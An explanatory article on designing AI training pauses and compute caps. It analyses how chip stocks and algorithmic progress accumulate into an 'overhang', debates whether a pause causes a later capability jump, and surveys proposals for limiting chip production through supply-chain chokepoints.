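# How to design AI pauses and compute caps that do not store up a later jump

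## What builds up during an AI pause?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to, or limit on, training more capable AI models. One company can pause alone, a state can require companies within its borders to pause, or several states can agree to a pause by treaty. Supporters usually want time to learn how to keep advanced systems under human control and for laws and institutions to adapt.

A pause can hold AI models still while the means of building stronger ones keep growing. Under a treaty that forbids only large training runs, for example, chip factories could keep working and researchers could keep finding cheaper ways to train. Writers on AI policy use the term "overhang" for the resulting gap between what developers could train and what the rules let them train. If the pause ends abruptly or one party breaks it, developers may close this gap quickly, causing a jump in capabilities. Testers,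 regulators and the public would then have less time to react than under the steady progress that the pause replaced. Researchers disagree about how large the jump would be, but any attempt to prevent one has to start by identifying what accumulates.

### How compute and algorithms produce capability

A modern AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model works through text, images or practice tasks, until the outputs improve. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The total that goes into a model is its training compute, which is determined by the number of chips, their speed in practice and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100, the field's standard reference chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second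 at its peak. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

More training compute generally yields a more capable model, as long as the developer also enlarges the model and its training data. Companies have relied on this heavily. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

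The other source of capability is algorithmic progress, which means improvements in method or data that reach the same capability with less training compute. Examples include the field's move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and better filtering of training text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures both the fall in compute needed for a fixed level of capability and the rise in capability achievable with a fixed amount of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the fall in compute by assuming that efficiency triples each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

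Effective compute combines the two sources in one number. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it, effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency:

E = C × A

Effective compute is A × C, where C is training compute in FLOP and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, in which A equals 1. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is what a developer using the old methods would need to get an equally good model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years training compute grew by seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and algorithmic efficiency by more than four. By that estimate, effective compute grew by more than eleven orders of magnitude, because the two terms multiply.

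The product is a simplification because it assumes that A is the same for small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives evidence against that assumption. Epoch AI describes one of its experiments, in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A method that researchers find on small machines during a pause may therefore improve efficiency far more when somebody applies it at full scale. But part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from scaling up a few older inventions, and that part would stall if nobody could do larger runs.

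### The stocks that can grow

Chips are the easiest stock to count. By early 2026, the world's AI chips equaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents (a chip's speed expressed as a number of H100s), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI (2026) reported that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped Google-designed chips totaling 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

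A ban on training would not by itself end chip purchases, because companies also use chips to run finished models for paying customers. They could keep buying chips for that purpose throughout a pause and switch them to training afterwards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that organisations other than the leading developers hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. The world total overstates what one training run could use, because a run needs chips with fast connections between them. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s.

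Factory capacity can also build up during a pause, and it determines how fast the stock of chips can grow once restrictions lift. The years after 2022 offer a partial precedent. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production lines to AI designs with little trouble. The essay estimates that the world's supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. The reserve of convertible capacity is now shrinking. The essay cites a forecast that AI will take 69% of memory-chip production in 2027, which leaves less capacity to convert. New factories that open during a pause would replenish the reserve.

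Better algorithms can build up during a pause because they need no construction. A new training method can exist as a paper, a file of code or something a researcher remembers, and a developer can use it in the next training run. Companies could also keep collecting and refining data while their large clusters did other work. Epoch AI suggests that better data, including text generated by other models, may account for most of the measured gains in efficiency. Algorithms are also harder to destroy than data centres, because a state cannot make people forget a published technique.

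Money and electric power take longer to put to use. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Nvidia and six financial institutions launched financing platforms that seek more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. During a pause, investors would move some of that money elsewhere and might hold some until the pause ended. The money they held could not add computing power quickly, because a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate. But if builders kept preparing sites and grid connections during the pause, much of that delay would be over before the pause ended. Developers could then use known algorithms in a training run at once, installed chips after some reorganisation, and money only after manufacturing and construction.

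### An older meaning of "overhang"

"Overhang" also has an older sense, from before the debate about pauses, and this still causes confusion. *Hardware overhang*, from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, uses the term for a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems once somebody develops the software. The owner of the first such system could copy it onto existing machines, so more would soon be running.

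Training a model takes far more computing than running one, so the chips used for training can run many copies. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* roughly guesses that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 chips to train and takes about 8 to run. On those figures, the training cluster alone could run 1,250 copies. The commenter adds that the ratio grows with the size of the model. A model three times as large takes three times as much computing to run but nine times as much to train, because it also needs more training data.

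An overhang of copies can build up without a pause. Some people have argued for hurrying on the grounds that if developers always built the largest model the world's hardware could support, there would never be idle machines for a new model to fill. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this reasoning because an AI that at first occupied much of the world's hardware might soon find algorithms that let thousands of its successors run on the same machines, and because the end of any large training run frees the chips that did the training.

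*Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, reports that the author's friends gave several different meanings for the term. It suggests a standard definition, under which an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. *Cruxes for overhang* uses much the same definition, but adds that developers must want to scale up and be permitted to, and proposes measuring the overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. This sense matters most for designing a pause. An older sense, which concerns how many copies of a model the available chips could run, is still relevant because there would be more chips to run a model trained just after a long pause.

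### Putting a number on the overhang

The gap can be written as a ratio:

overhang = feasible effective compute ÷ permitted effective compute

Feasible effective compute is the effective compute of the largest run a developer could promptly carry out with available chips and known methods. Permitted effective compute is that of the largest run the rules allow. The overhang is the ratio of feasible to permitted effective compute. A ratio of 1 means the rules don't limit the largest run, and a ratio of 100 means the largest feasible run has 100 times the effective compute of the largest permitted one. Because effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the overhang also splits into a hardware factor and an algorithmic factor.

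How much each factor builds up depends on what the rules forbid. Suppose a compute cap legally limits the training compute of a single model but lets developers use any method within that limit. Better algorithms then raise feasible and permitted effective compute by the same proportion, so A cancels out of the ratio. The permitted models become more capable every year, and the overhang consists only of hardware. Under a complete halt, developers are also barred from applying new methods, so both factors build up.

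This example assumes that all new training stops for three years, while the hardware available for the largest run doubles every year and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The baseline is the last run before the halt, because comparing against the training allowed during the halt would mean dividing by zero.

| Years since the halt began | Hardware for the largest run | Algorithmic efficiency | Feasible effective compute |
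|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 216 |

The first run after the halt could use 8 times as much compute as the last run before it, with methods 27 times as efficient, which gives 8 × 27 = 216 times the effective compute. If the last run before the halt used 10²⁶ FLOP, the new one would use 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and perform as well as a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the old methods.

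Without a halt, developers would also have reached 216 after three years at the same growth rates, but gradually, with sixfold growth each year. The halt removes the intermediate models and the chance to study them. A partial halt would have left a smaller overhang, of 27 if it had frozen hardware but not research, and 8 if it had frozen research but not hardware.

Capability has no natural unit, but on the scales researchers have built, it tends to rise by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. A model with 216 times the effective compute is therefore not 216 times as capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, while the inputs have multiplied. If training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold,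 a fifteenfold increase in effective compute added 14 points, and a 216-fold increase would add about 28 points, or two years of progress at the recent pace. This is less than the three years the halt lasts because the example lets hardware grow more slowly than training compute has grown. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is the best guess in Epoch AI's essay, the 216-fold increase would add only about 19 points.

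These conversions are rough, and an index of test scores is a poor guide to which abilities would come with the extra points. A gain of twenty points might make a model a better assistant, or it might enable the model to do AI research without human help. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is most valuable to safety researchers when models are already close to dangerous, so a jump through that range would be worse than a jump of the same size at a lower level of capability.

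### The MIRI agreement and Plan A

Most pause proposals are too brief to show what would happen to each stock. Two are detailed enough, and their goals differ.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while people keep the use of today's systems. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues grant that five years might already reduce the risk a good deal, but they plan for longer because nobody knows how hard alignment, or making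 an AI's goals match what people intend, will be. They would restrict both training and research because they expect capabilities to keep rising through whichever one was left unrestricted. They say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 forecast of a race that ends in disaster. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors set it out in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) presented on 9 July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of a policy they recommend but do not predict. In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Development continues throughout, but slowly and in the open. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, summarises how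 AI advances under a rising joint ceiling to about the level of the most gifted humans by the mid-2030s, then stops there while those systems work on alignment. The blogger explains that the plan does not allow for a halt of many decades because arms-control deals tend to lapse, a hidden project might catch up, and training keeps getting cheaper. *AI 2040* compares Plan A with several alternatives, including a shutdown it calls Plan S, a name also used for the MIRI agreement.

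Because the two plans have different aims, they also store up different things. The MIRI agreement tries to hold back both factors in the ratio, but it lets existing chips remain in use, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a country breaking the treaty could therefore move fast. Plan A holds back software and deliberately lets hardware grow. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, calculates that the world's computing power would increase about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 under the plan, and about 100-fold again by 2040. Meanwhile, companies would publish algorithms that nobody had permission to use. The ratio measures only the first training run after a collapse, but Davidson is also concerned about what follows. AI systems that do research run on chips too, so a larger stock would speed up every later improvement. *Additional research for Plan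 A*, by one of the plan's authors, responds to the criticism by asking for a worked-out variant that would restrain capabilities mainly by limiting compute.

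## Does a pause really lead to a later jump?

An overhang leads to a jump only if developers use it up quickly. Many opponents of a pause expect them to, and conclude that pausing would make AI more dangerous than continuing development. This overhang objection depends on political as well as technical claims, and people who have examined it disagree about both.

### The overhang objection

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for an online debate about pausing, makes the argument most fully. Belrose says engineers make any complex system safe by building it, watching it fail, correcting it and trying again. AI researchers can work this way as long as each new model is only modestly stronger than the last, because they have time to find its faults and can use well-tested older models to help. A sudden rise in capability leaves no time for this, and Belrose attributes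 almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to such rises. Belrose expects progress to stay gradual without a pause, because each further gain in performance takes a larger increase in compute.

Belrose then argues that a politically realistic pause would probably restrict AI training but not chip development, because consumer electronics, science and business all use the same kinds of chip. Most proposals in 2023 took this form. From 2006 to 2021, the computing speed that a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much speed after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year one. If the government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the better hardware immediately. As Scott Alexander summarises the argument in *Pause For Thought* (2023), such a pause is counterproductive because gradual progress lets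 people debug relatively simple AIs before they face powerful ones.

Belrose's figures leave out growth in the number of chips, so on this point the objection is stronger than Belrose made it. A doubling every 2.5 years gives only a 2.3-fold gain over three years, whereas hardware grew eightfold in the three-year example above. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has lately grown even faster than in that example.

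It is also still current. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends. It also notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The policy writer Anton Leicht counts today's small overhang among the reasons that AI development is going fairly well and that governments should not disturb it.

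*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026) replies that any overhang matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when AI systems do AI research without humans. This also challenges Belrose's premise, because if progress is about to speed up anyway, a jump may come even without a pause. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises a similar doubt by suggesting that intelligence may have thresholds beyond which modest improvements have enormous effects, as they did when humans evolved from apes. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That may be a reason to distrust Altman's use of the argument, but it does not make the argument wrong.

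### Two conditions for a jump

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that capping training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. Developers must also then be able to get most of the way back to where they would have been without the cap.

A cap that stays in force and that nobody can evade causes no jump, however large the overhang. But a cap could end suddenly if it expired on a set date, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it because opinion had changed or a rival state had pulled ahead. Stein-Perlman considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

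Belrose thinks a later jump is likely. If some countries stay outside the pause, their progress sets a deadline for the countries inside it, and a government that sees rivals catching up will not want to lift the pause slowly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this deadline for a leader with a six-month head start, who can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes. That figure is mostly an assumption, because the model is calibrated to a follower catch-up time of 12 months. Still, it illustrates how soon a one-sided pause could come under pressure, even if its supporters meant it to last for years.

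Some historical evidence supports the opposite view. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, argues that governments rarely lift a restriction completely. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban comes up for renewal, and the industry that opposes it has less money and influence than before. When a ban does end, other rules tend to replace it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. After a conference at Asilomar in 1975, strict guidelines replaced the halt, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

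Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) counts the same moratorium among those that ended quickly. Both descriptions are right, because scientists soon went back to work but could not at once do everything they had been free to do before. Barnett also suggests that if people foresee a jump, they may refuse to lift an AI pause, or lift it only very slowly. That caution would restrain governments that end a pause by choice, but it would not help if a treaty collapsed because one party cheated or left.

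### How far developers could catch up

For the second condition, Stein-Perlman compares two simplified models. In one, an underlying trend of progress continues during the pause, and developers return to it as soon as they can afterward. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a three-year pause leaves AI permanently three years behind. The table applies both models, and a case halfway between them, to a three-year pause. It assumes that any catching up happens within a year after the pause ends.

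| Share of missed progress that developers recover | Progress in the first year after the pause | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 years' worth | None |
| Half | 2.5 years' worth | 1.5 years |
| None | 1 year's worth | 3 years |

If developers recover a share r of the progress they missed during a pause of T years, the first year afterwards brings 1 + rT years' worth of progress, and a delay of (1 − r)T years remains. For a pause of a given length, a larger jump therefore means a smaller lasting delay. A company that pauses alone likewise falls back (1 − r)T years relative to its rivals, so it regains its full lead only if it recovers all the progress it missed.

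Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in the middle and offers a thought experiment to help find where. Suppose someone had trained a model in 2018, about five years before GPT-4 came out, using as much compute as GPT-4 needed. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then compute matters most, and a developer with enough chips could leap ahead. If it would have been much worse, then developers depend on what they learn in the years between, and buying chips would not let them skip those years.

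Several feedback loops make full recovery after a pause unlikely. Developers learn from one generation of models how to build the next, so a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if the same team did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. New models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and they attract investors and skilled researchers. People who use the models generate data for later training, and AI tools speed up the research itself. The trend that developers would be trying to rejoin therefore depends partly on their own continued work. A ban on all new models would interrupt most of these loops, while a cap on the size of training runs would let companies keep improving their products, earning money and collecting data.

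*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) makes a broader version of this point, arguing that a pause would lower demand for almost every input at once, including chips, research, engineering tools and new staff. Developers would then have to rebuild several of these inputs, and many of the steps have to happen in order. The post also cites the 2023 AI chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not remove all the bottlenecks together.

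One of these bottlenecks is how fast developers could add chips after a pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds a year to the time it takes to expand. A lab can get around this for a year or two by using a larger share of its existing chips for training. A lab coming out of a pause could do the same, so its first increase in training compute might be quick and later ones much slower.

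The size of that first increase would depend on how many chips companies had bought in the meantime. Leicht, replying to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, doubts that the industry's current financial structure could survive a pause, because the market depends on continual building. AI developers would take a substantial loss, and owners would put some chips to other uses. Leicht does not find this reassuring, because people now know that advanced AI is feasible in principle, and some would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ways the pause's rules did not cover.

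### What happened with other technologies

If overhangs usually lead to jumps, the pattern should appear in other technologies whose development stopped while their inputs improved. Heninger looked for it in the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of particular products, and in 21 case studies of technological progress that AI Impacts had compiled. Heninger searched their several hundred graphs for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the earlier trend. A case counted as an overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. Heninger also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

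The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engines had improved greatly by then, and once private buyers could get jet engines, drivers raised the record very fast for two years. The record still did not quite return to its earlier trend, and another pause followed.

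The graph for optical fibre fits better, because it shows a pause and then a full return to trend, but the pause came from the technology itself. Engineers could not move to the next generation of cables until they had made three separate changes work together. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another.

Prohibition, the United States' ban on alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, ended completely. During the ban, American industry in general became more efficient, and other countries kept brewing and distilling. Heninger found no usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after repeal than before the ban, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

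People expect little catching up in technologies other than AI, such as nuclear power. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper to build in the United States in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut costs about tenfold, to their 1960s level. If costs instead fell to where the old trend would have taken them by now, reactors would be about a million times cheaper, though Heninger grants that the trend would probably not have lasted that long anyway.

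Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump ahead. The survey includes several hundred graphs, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests because very few of the technologies went through a pause that had an outside cause and later ended completely. In the closest of these few cases, progress did speed up. Readers suggested warship building after the Washington Naval Treaty as another possible test, but there is little reliable data on it, and it is more useful for understanding how limits end.

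A commenter on AI Impacts' blog suggests that AI might differ from the technologies in the survey because its bottleneck may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. For many of the surveyed technologies, the bottleneck was research into the technology itself, which stops when development stops.

Heninger's own account contains a partial answer. Record-breaking cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engines improved regardless of what happened to the cars. AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs), so a pause on AI should slow the improvement of both. AI's share of chip production has risen since Heninger wrote, which strengthens the argument, provided that a pause would reduce demand. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in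 frontier development. Liu (2026), in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*, reported that sources in the chip industry still expected demand for AI infrastructure to rise. A call for restraint is much weaker than a law, and people who sell chips have reason to sound confident. But even a law would leave the demand from companies that run existing models if it restricted only training.

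### Modelling the rebound

A few people have tried to calculate how fast progress would be once it resumed. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a LessWrong post, treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of three quantities: spending on training, compute per dollar, and software efficiency (capability per unit of compute). Each quantity can rise only so far, and its overhang is how much further it can rise. In the model, explosive growth begins when the sum reaches 36, or 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute, at which point AI can do most intellectual work.

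Because the threshold stays at 36, holding one quantity back means the others must rise further before AI reaches it. If a pause mainly slows software research while spending and hardware keep growing, the world reaches the threshold with more software improvement still to come. The post assumes that this is the worst overhang to have left, because it is the largest and because AI researchers could use it up faster than anyone could build chip factories.

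The post simulates a world in which spending on training uses up its overhang three times as fast before the threshold, which also leaves more software improvement unused. Its claim that a pause on software research would have a similar effect is an inference from this simulation, because it does not simulate a pause. The maximum speed of growth rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, though the remaining overhangs could sustain that speed only briefly. Most of the increase comes from the assumption that a larger training cluster can run more AI researchers as soon as training ends. Without that assumption, the maximum rises only from 25.5 to 28. The post describes these numbers as illustrative, since its author chose several parameters arbitrarily and spent 33 hours on the work.

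Tom Davidson objected in a comment that the model treats the spending overhang as constant. The overhang depends on what fraction of the world's AI chips the largest training run uses, and Davidson pointed out that it doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on producing chips. Spending more on training now would give the overhang less time to grow, and the model misses this benefit. The omission matters just as much for studying pauses, because a model with a constant spending overhang cannot represent chips piling up while developers wait, which was Belrose's main worry.

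Two models from 2026 do let compute grow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) covers the period between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts about 18 months. The first half of the rise in capability takes 15 months and the second half only 3, because better AI speeds up research. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research.

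Suppose a lab reaches the halfway point and pauses for 12 months while its compute keeps growing. On these figures, its compute doubles twice, to four times the original amount, and the lab then advances twice as fast as it would have without the pause. It covers the second half in about a month and a half instead of three months, so it reaches the end about ten and a half months late. The pause does lead to a jump, but the jump makes up only a small part of the delay. Safety researchers gain 12 months with the halfway model and lose a month and a half with the stronger ones. They lose overall only if a month with the stronger models is worth more than eight months with the halfway model.

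This calculation leaves out any better algorithms that researchers find during the pause, which would make the second half even shorter. But it supports a point in *Against "argument from overhang risk"*. A jump reduces the time researchers have only to the extent that developers use up the overhang faster than they would otherwise have passed through the same range of capability. If they would have passed through that range in only months anyway, researchers can't lose much time.

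Moving through the range faster might still be more dangerous in itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the risk from a dangerous model existing, which grows with time, from the risk of each advance to a new level of capability. Its main calculation assumes that the monthly risk from advances is proportional to their speed. Doubling the speed then doubles the monthly risk but halves the number of months, so the total risk from advances stays the same. The overhang objection requires the monthly risk to rise more steeply than the speed. For example, if doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly risk, the total would double. That could happen if governments and safety teams need some minimum time to respond to each advance, but the evidence does not yet settle whether it would. The result also depends on whether the pause comes early or late in the period.

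### Which stocks to hold down, and how to end the pause

The objection is strongest against a pause that restricts training, lets chips accumulate and then ends abruptly. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a pause without these weaknesses. It would stop work worldwide on stronger general AI, production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and research into algorithms that could contribute significantly to stronger AI. Karnofsky would support such a pause in a world that shared his concerns, but he is less certain about a partial one.

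Chips and algorithms are the main things to keep from accumulating during a pause, because developers could use both soon after it ended. Limiting only one would let the other accumulate.

How the pause ends can matter as much as how large the overhang is. In the earlier example, a three-year halt left a 216-fold overhang. If feasible effective compute keeps growing sixfold a year after the halt and the government closes the gap in one year, the effective compute of the largest permitted run grows 1,296-fold (216 × 6) in that year. Closing the gap over three years means 36-fold growth a year, and over six years about 15-fold. If the halt had also frozen hardware, the overhang would have been 27-fold, and closing it over three years would mean 18-fold growth a year.

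All of these rates are above the sixfold growth of a world that never paused. Belrose objects to gradual lifting because, although it can soften the jump, closing the gap still means that the hardware developers may legally use improves faster than it would have without a pause. To keep growth down to the old rate, a government would have to leave part of the gap open or slow the growth of chips and algorithms.

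Stein-Perlman advises governments designing a ceiling on training compute to decide at the same time what will follow it, and prefers raising the ceiling gradually, or auditing training runs for safety, over letting the ceiling expire. Such a plan works only while someone can enforce it. If a treaty collapses, the jump will depend on how many chips and unused methods the parties have by then and how quickly they can start using them.

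## How could chip production be limited during a pause?

AI chips have short working lives, so the stock at the end of a long pause would consist mostly of chips made since it began. IFP, a think tank in Washington, finds that companies have kept using older generations of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. The stock is also growing rapidly, so much of it is new. By December 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which had been shipping for about a year, provided nearly twice as much total computing power as the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A government that controlled new production would therefore control most of the stock within a few years without confiscating any chips.

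### Who controls each step

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites estimates that making semiconductors can take more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. One missing input can stop output far down the chain. A limit on chip production can therefore work without covering the whole industry, as long as it applies to a step that no chipmaker can avoid.

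Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide from the campaign group PauseAI, puts their price at about $200 million each and notes that ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for the optics. A ban on sales of these machines would stop new advanced factories from opening, but existing ones could keep printing chips for years. Governments could also forbid ASML to service installed machines, which would limit production sooner because factories need spare parts, specialist engineers and continual adjustment. PauseAI says the machines also have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

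Factories called fabs use the machines to make logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips used in AI, according to Scher and colleagues. In late 2025, most AI chips came from one family of TSMC processes, which probably only two or three fabs could run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that AI chip production needs fewer than 20 fabs. A limit on logic chips would be hard to confine to AI, though, because some of the same processes also make chips for smartphones.

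An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate this market. Few other products use HBM, so limiting its production would mainly affect AI.

During packaging, companies join the processor and its memory into a single unit. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips, and another Taiwanese company, ASE, is also a large supplier. Inspectors can test a packaged chip's speed and record its serial number, which makes packaging the most convenient stage at which to count output against a limit.

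| Step | Main suppliers | What a limit would affect |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, with optics from Zeiss | Future capacity for all advanced chips |
| Logic chips | TSMC, then Samsung | Current output of AI, phone and computer chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Current output, mostly of AI chips |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE | Current output, mostly of AI chips |

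Suppliers further up the chain, such as the Japanese wafer makers Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, serve the whole semiconductor industry, so limiting them would do much more harm outside AI. Scher and colleagues would begin by monitoring HBM, logic chips and all later production stages, along with key inputs such as EUV machines.

*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new chip production looks considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Monitoring would become much harder if AI chips could be made without enormous factories, but the paper calls that possibility speculative because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex.

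### Four designs

Governments could let factories make any number of chips while inspectors track each one. They could instead allow only enough production to replace chips that wear out, let the total number of chips grow by a fixed percentage each year, or stop production.

Article VI of the MIRI agreement starts by having inspectors track each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until its owner installs it in a declared data centre. Any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Tracking would make it hard to divert chips to a secret project, but it would not keep chips from accumulating in declared data centres, where a government that left the agreement could seize them.

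Paragraph 7 therefore also lets the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The stated purpose is to prevent excess production capacity from shortening breakout time, meaning how long a party that abandoned the pause would need to build the prohibited system. The limits would allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The draft sets no number and does not oblige the council to use the power.

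Scher and colleagues treat a full halt in production as a fallback in case inspectors cannot monitor it or prevent smuggling. Even a halt would need some monitoring to confirm that factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that satellite images and electricity use could confirm a shutdown, while inspections inside a working factory could check that it had not exceeded a limit on the number of chips it made.

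In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues for halting production by closing the leading factories and compensating their owners. Krueger would also get rid of existing AI chips. As AI becomes cheaper to build, Krueger expects governments to drift towards mass surveillance to keep it out of dangerous hands. They would have much less to watch if the hardware no longer existed. Krueger adds that every year of delay makes the plan harder to carry out, because more chips exist and more people know how to make them.

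Scher and colleagues accept that dismantling existing chips and the supply chain could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. But they doubt that this is worth losing the use of all AI chips, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify what their owners do with them. A halt could also make a secret project with 100,000 chips the world's leading one, because almost no other chips would be left. The same project would be minor in a world with tens of millions of chips.

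### How many chips replacement takes

On average, the number of new chips needed to keep the stock constant is

annual replacement = chip stock ÷ working life

A stock of 20 million H100-equivalents with a working life of five years therefore needs 4 million a year.

That average is right only if the chips' ages are evenly spread, but in a fast-growing industry most chips are new. Suppose the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of sales. It would have grown from 8 million to 20 million chips in the year before the limit, so 12 million would be less than a year old. Very few would reach age five soon after the limit began. The table shows this stock over five years under either a flat allowance of 4 million new H100-equivalents a year or a full halt. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

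| Year of the limit | Wearing out during the year | Stock with 4 million new a year | Stock with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 23.7 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 20.2 | 0.2 |

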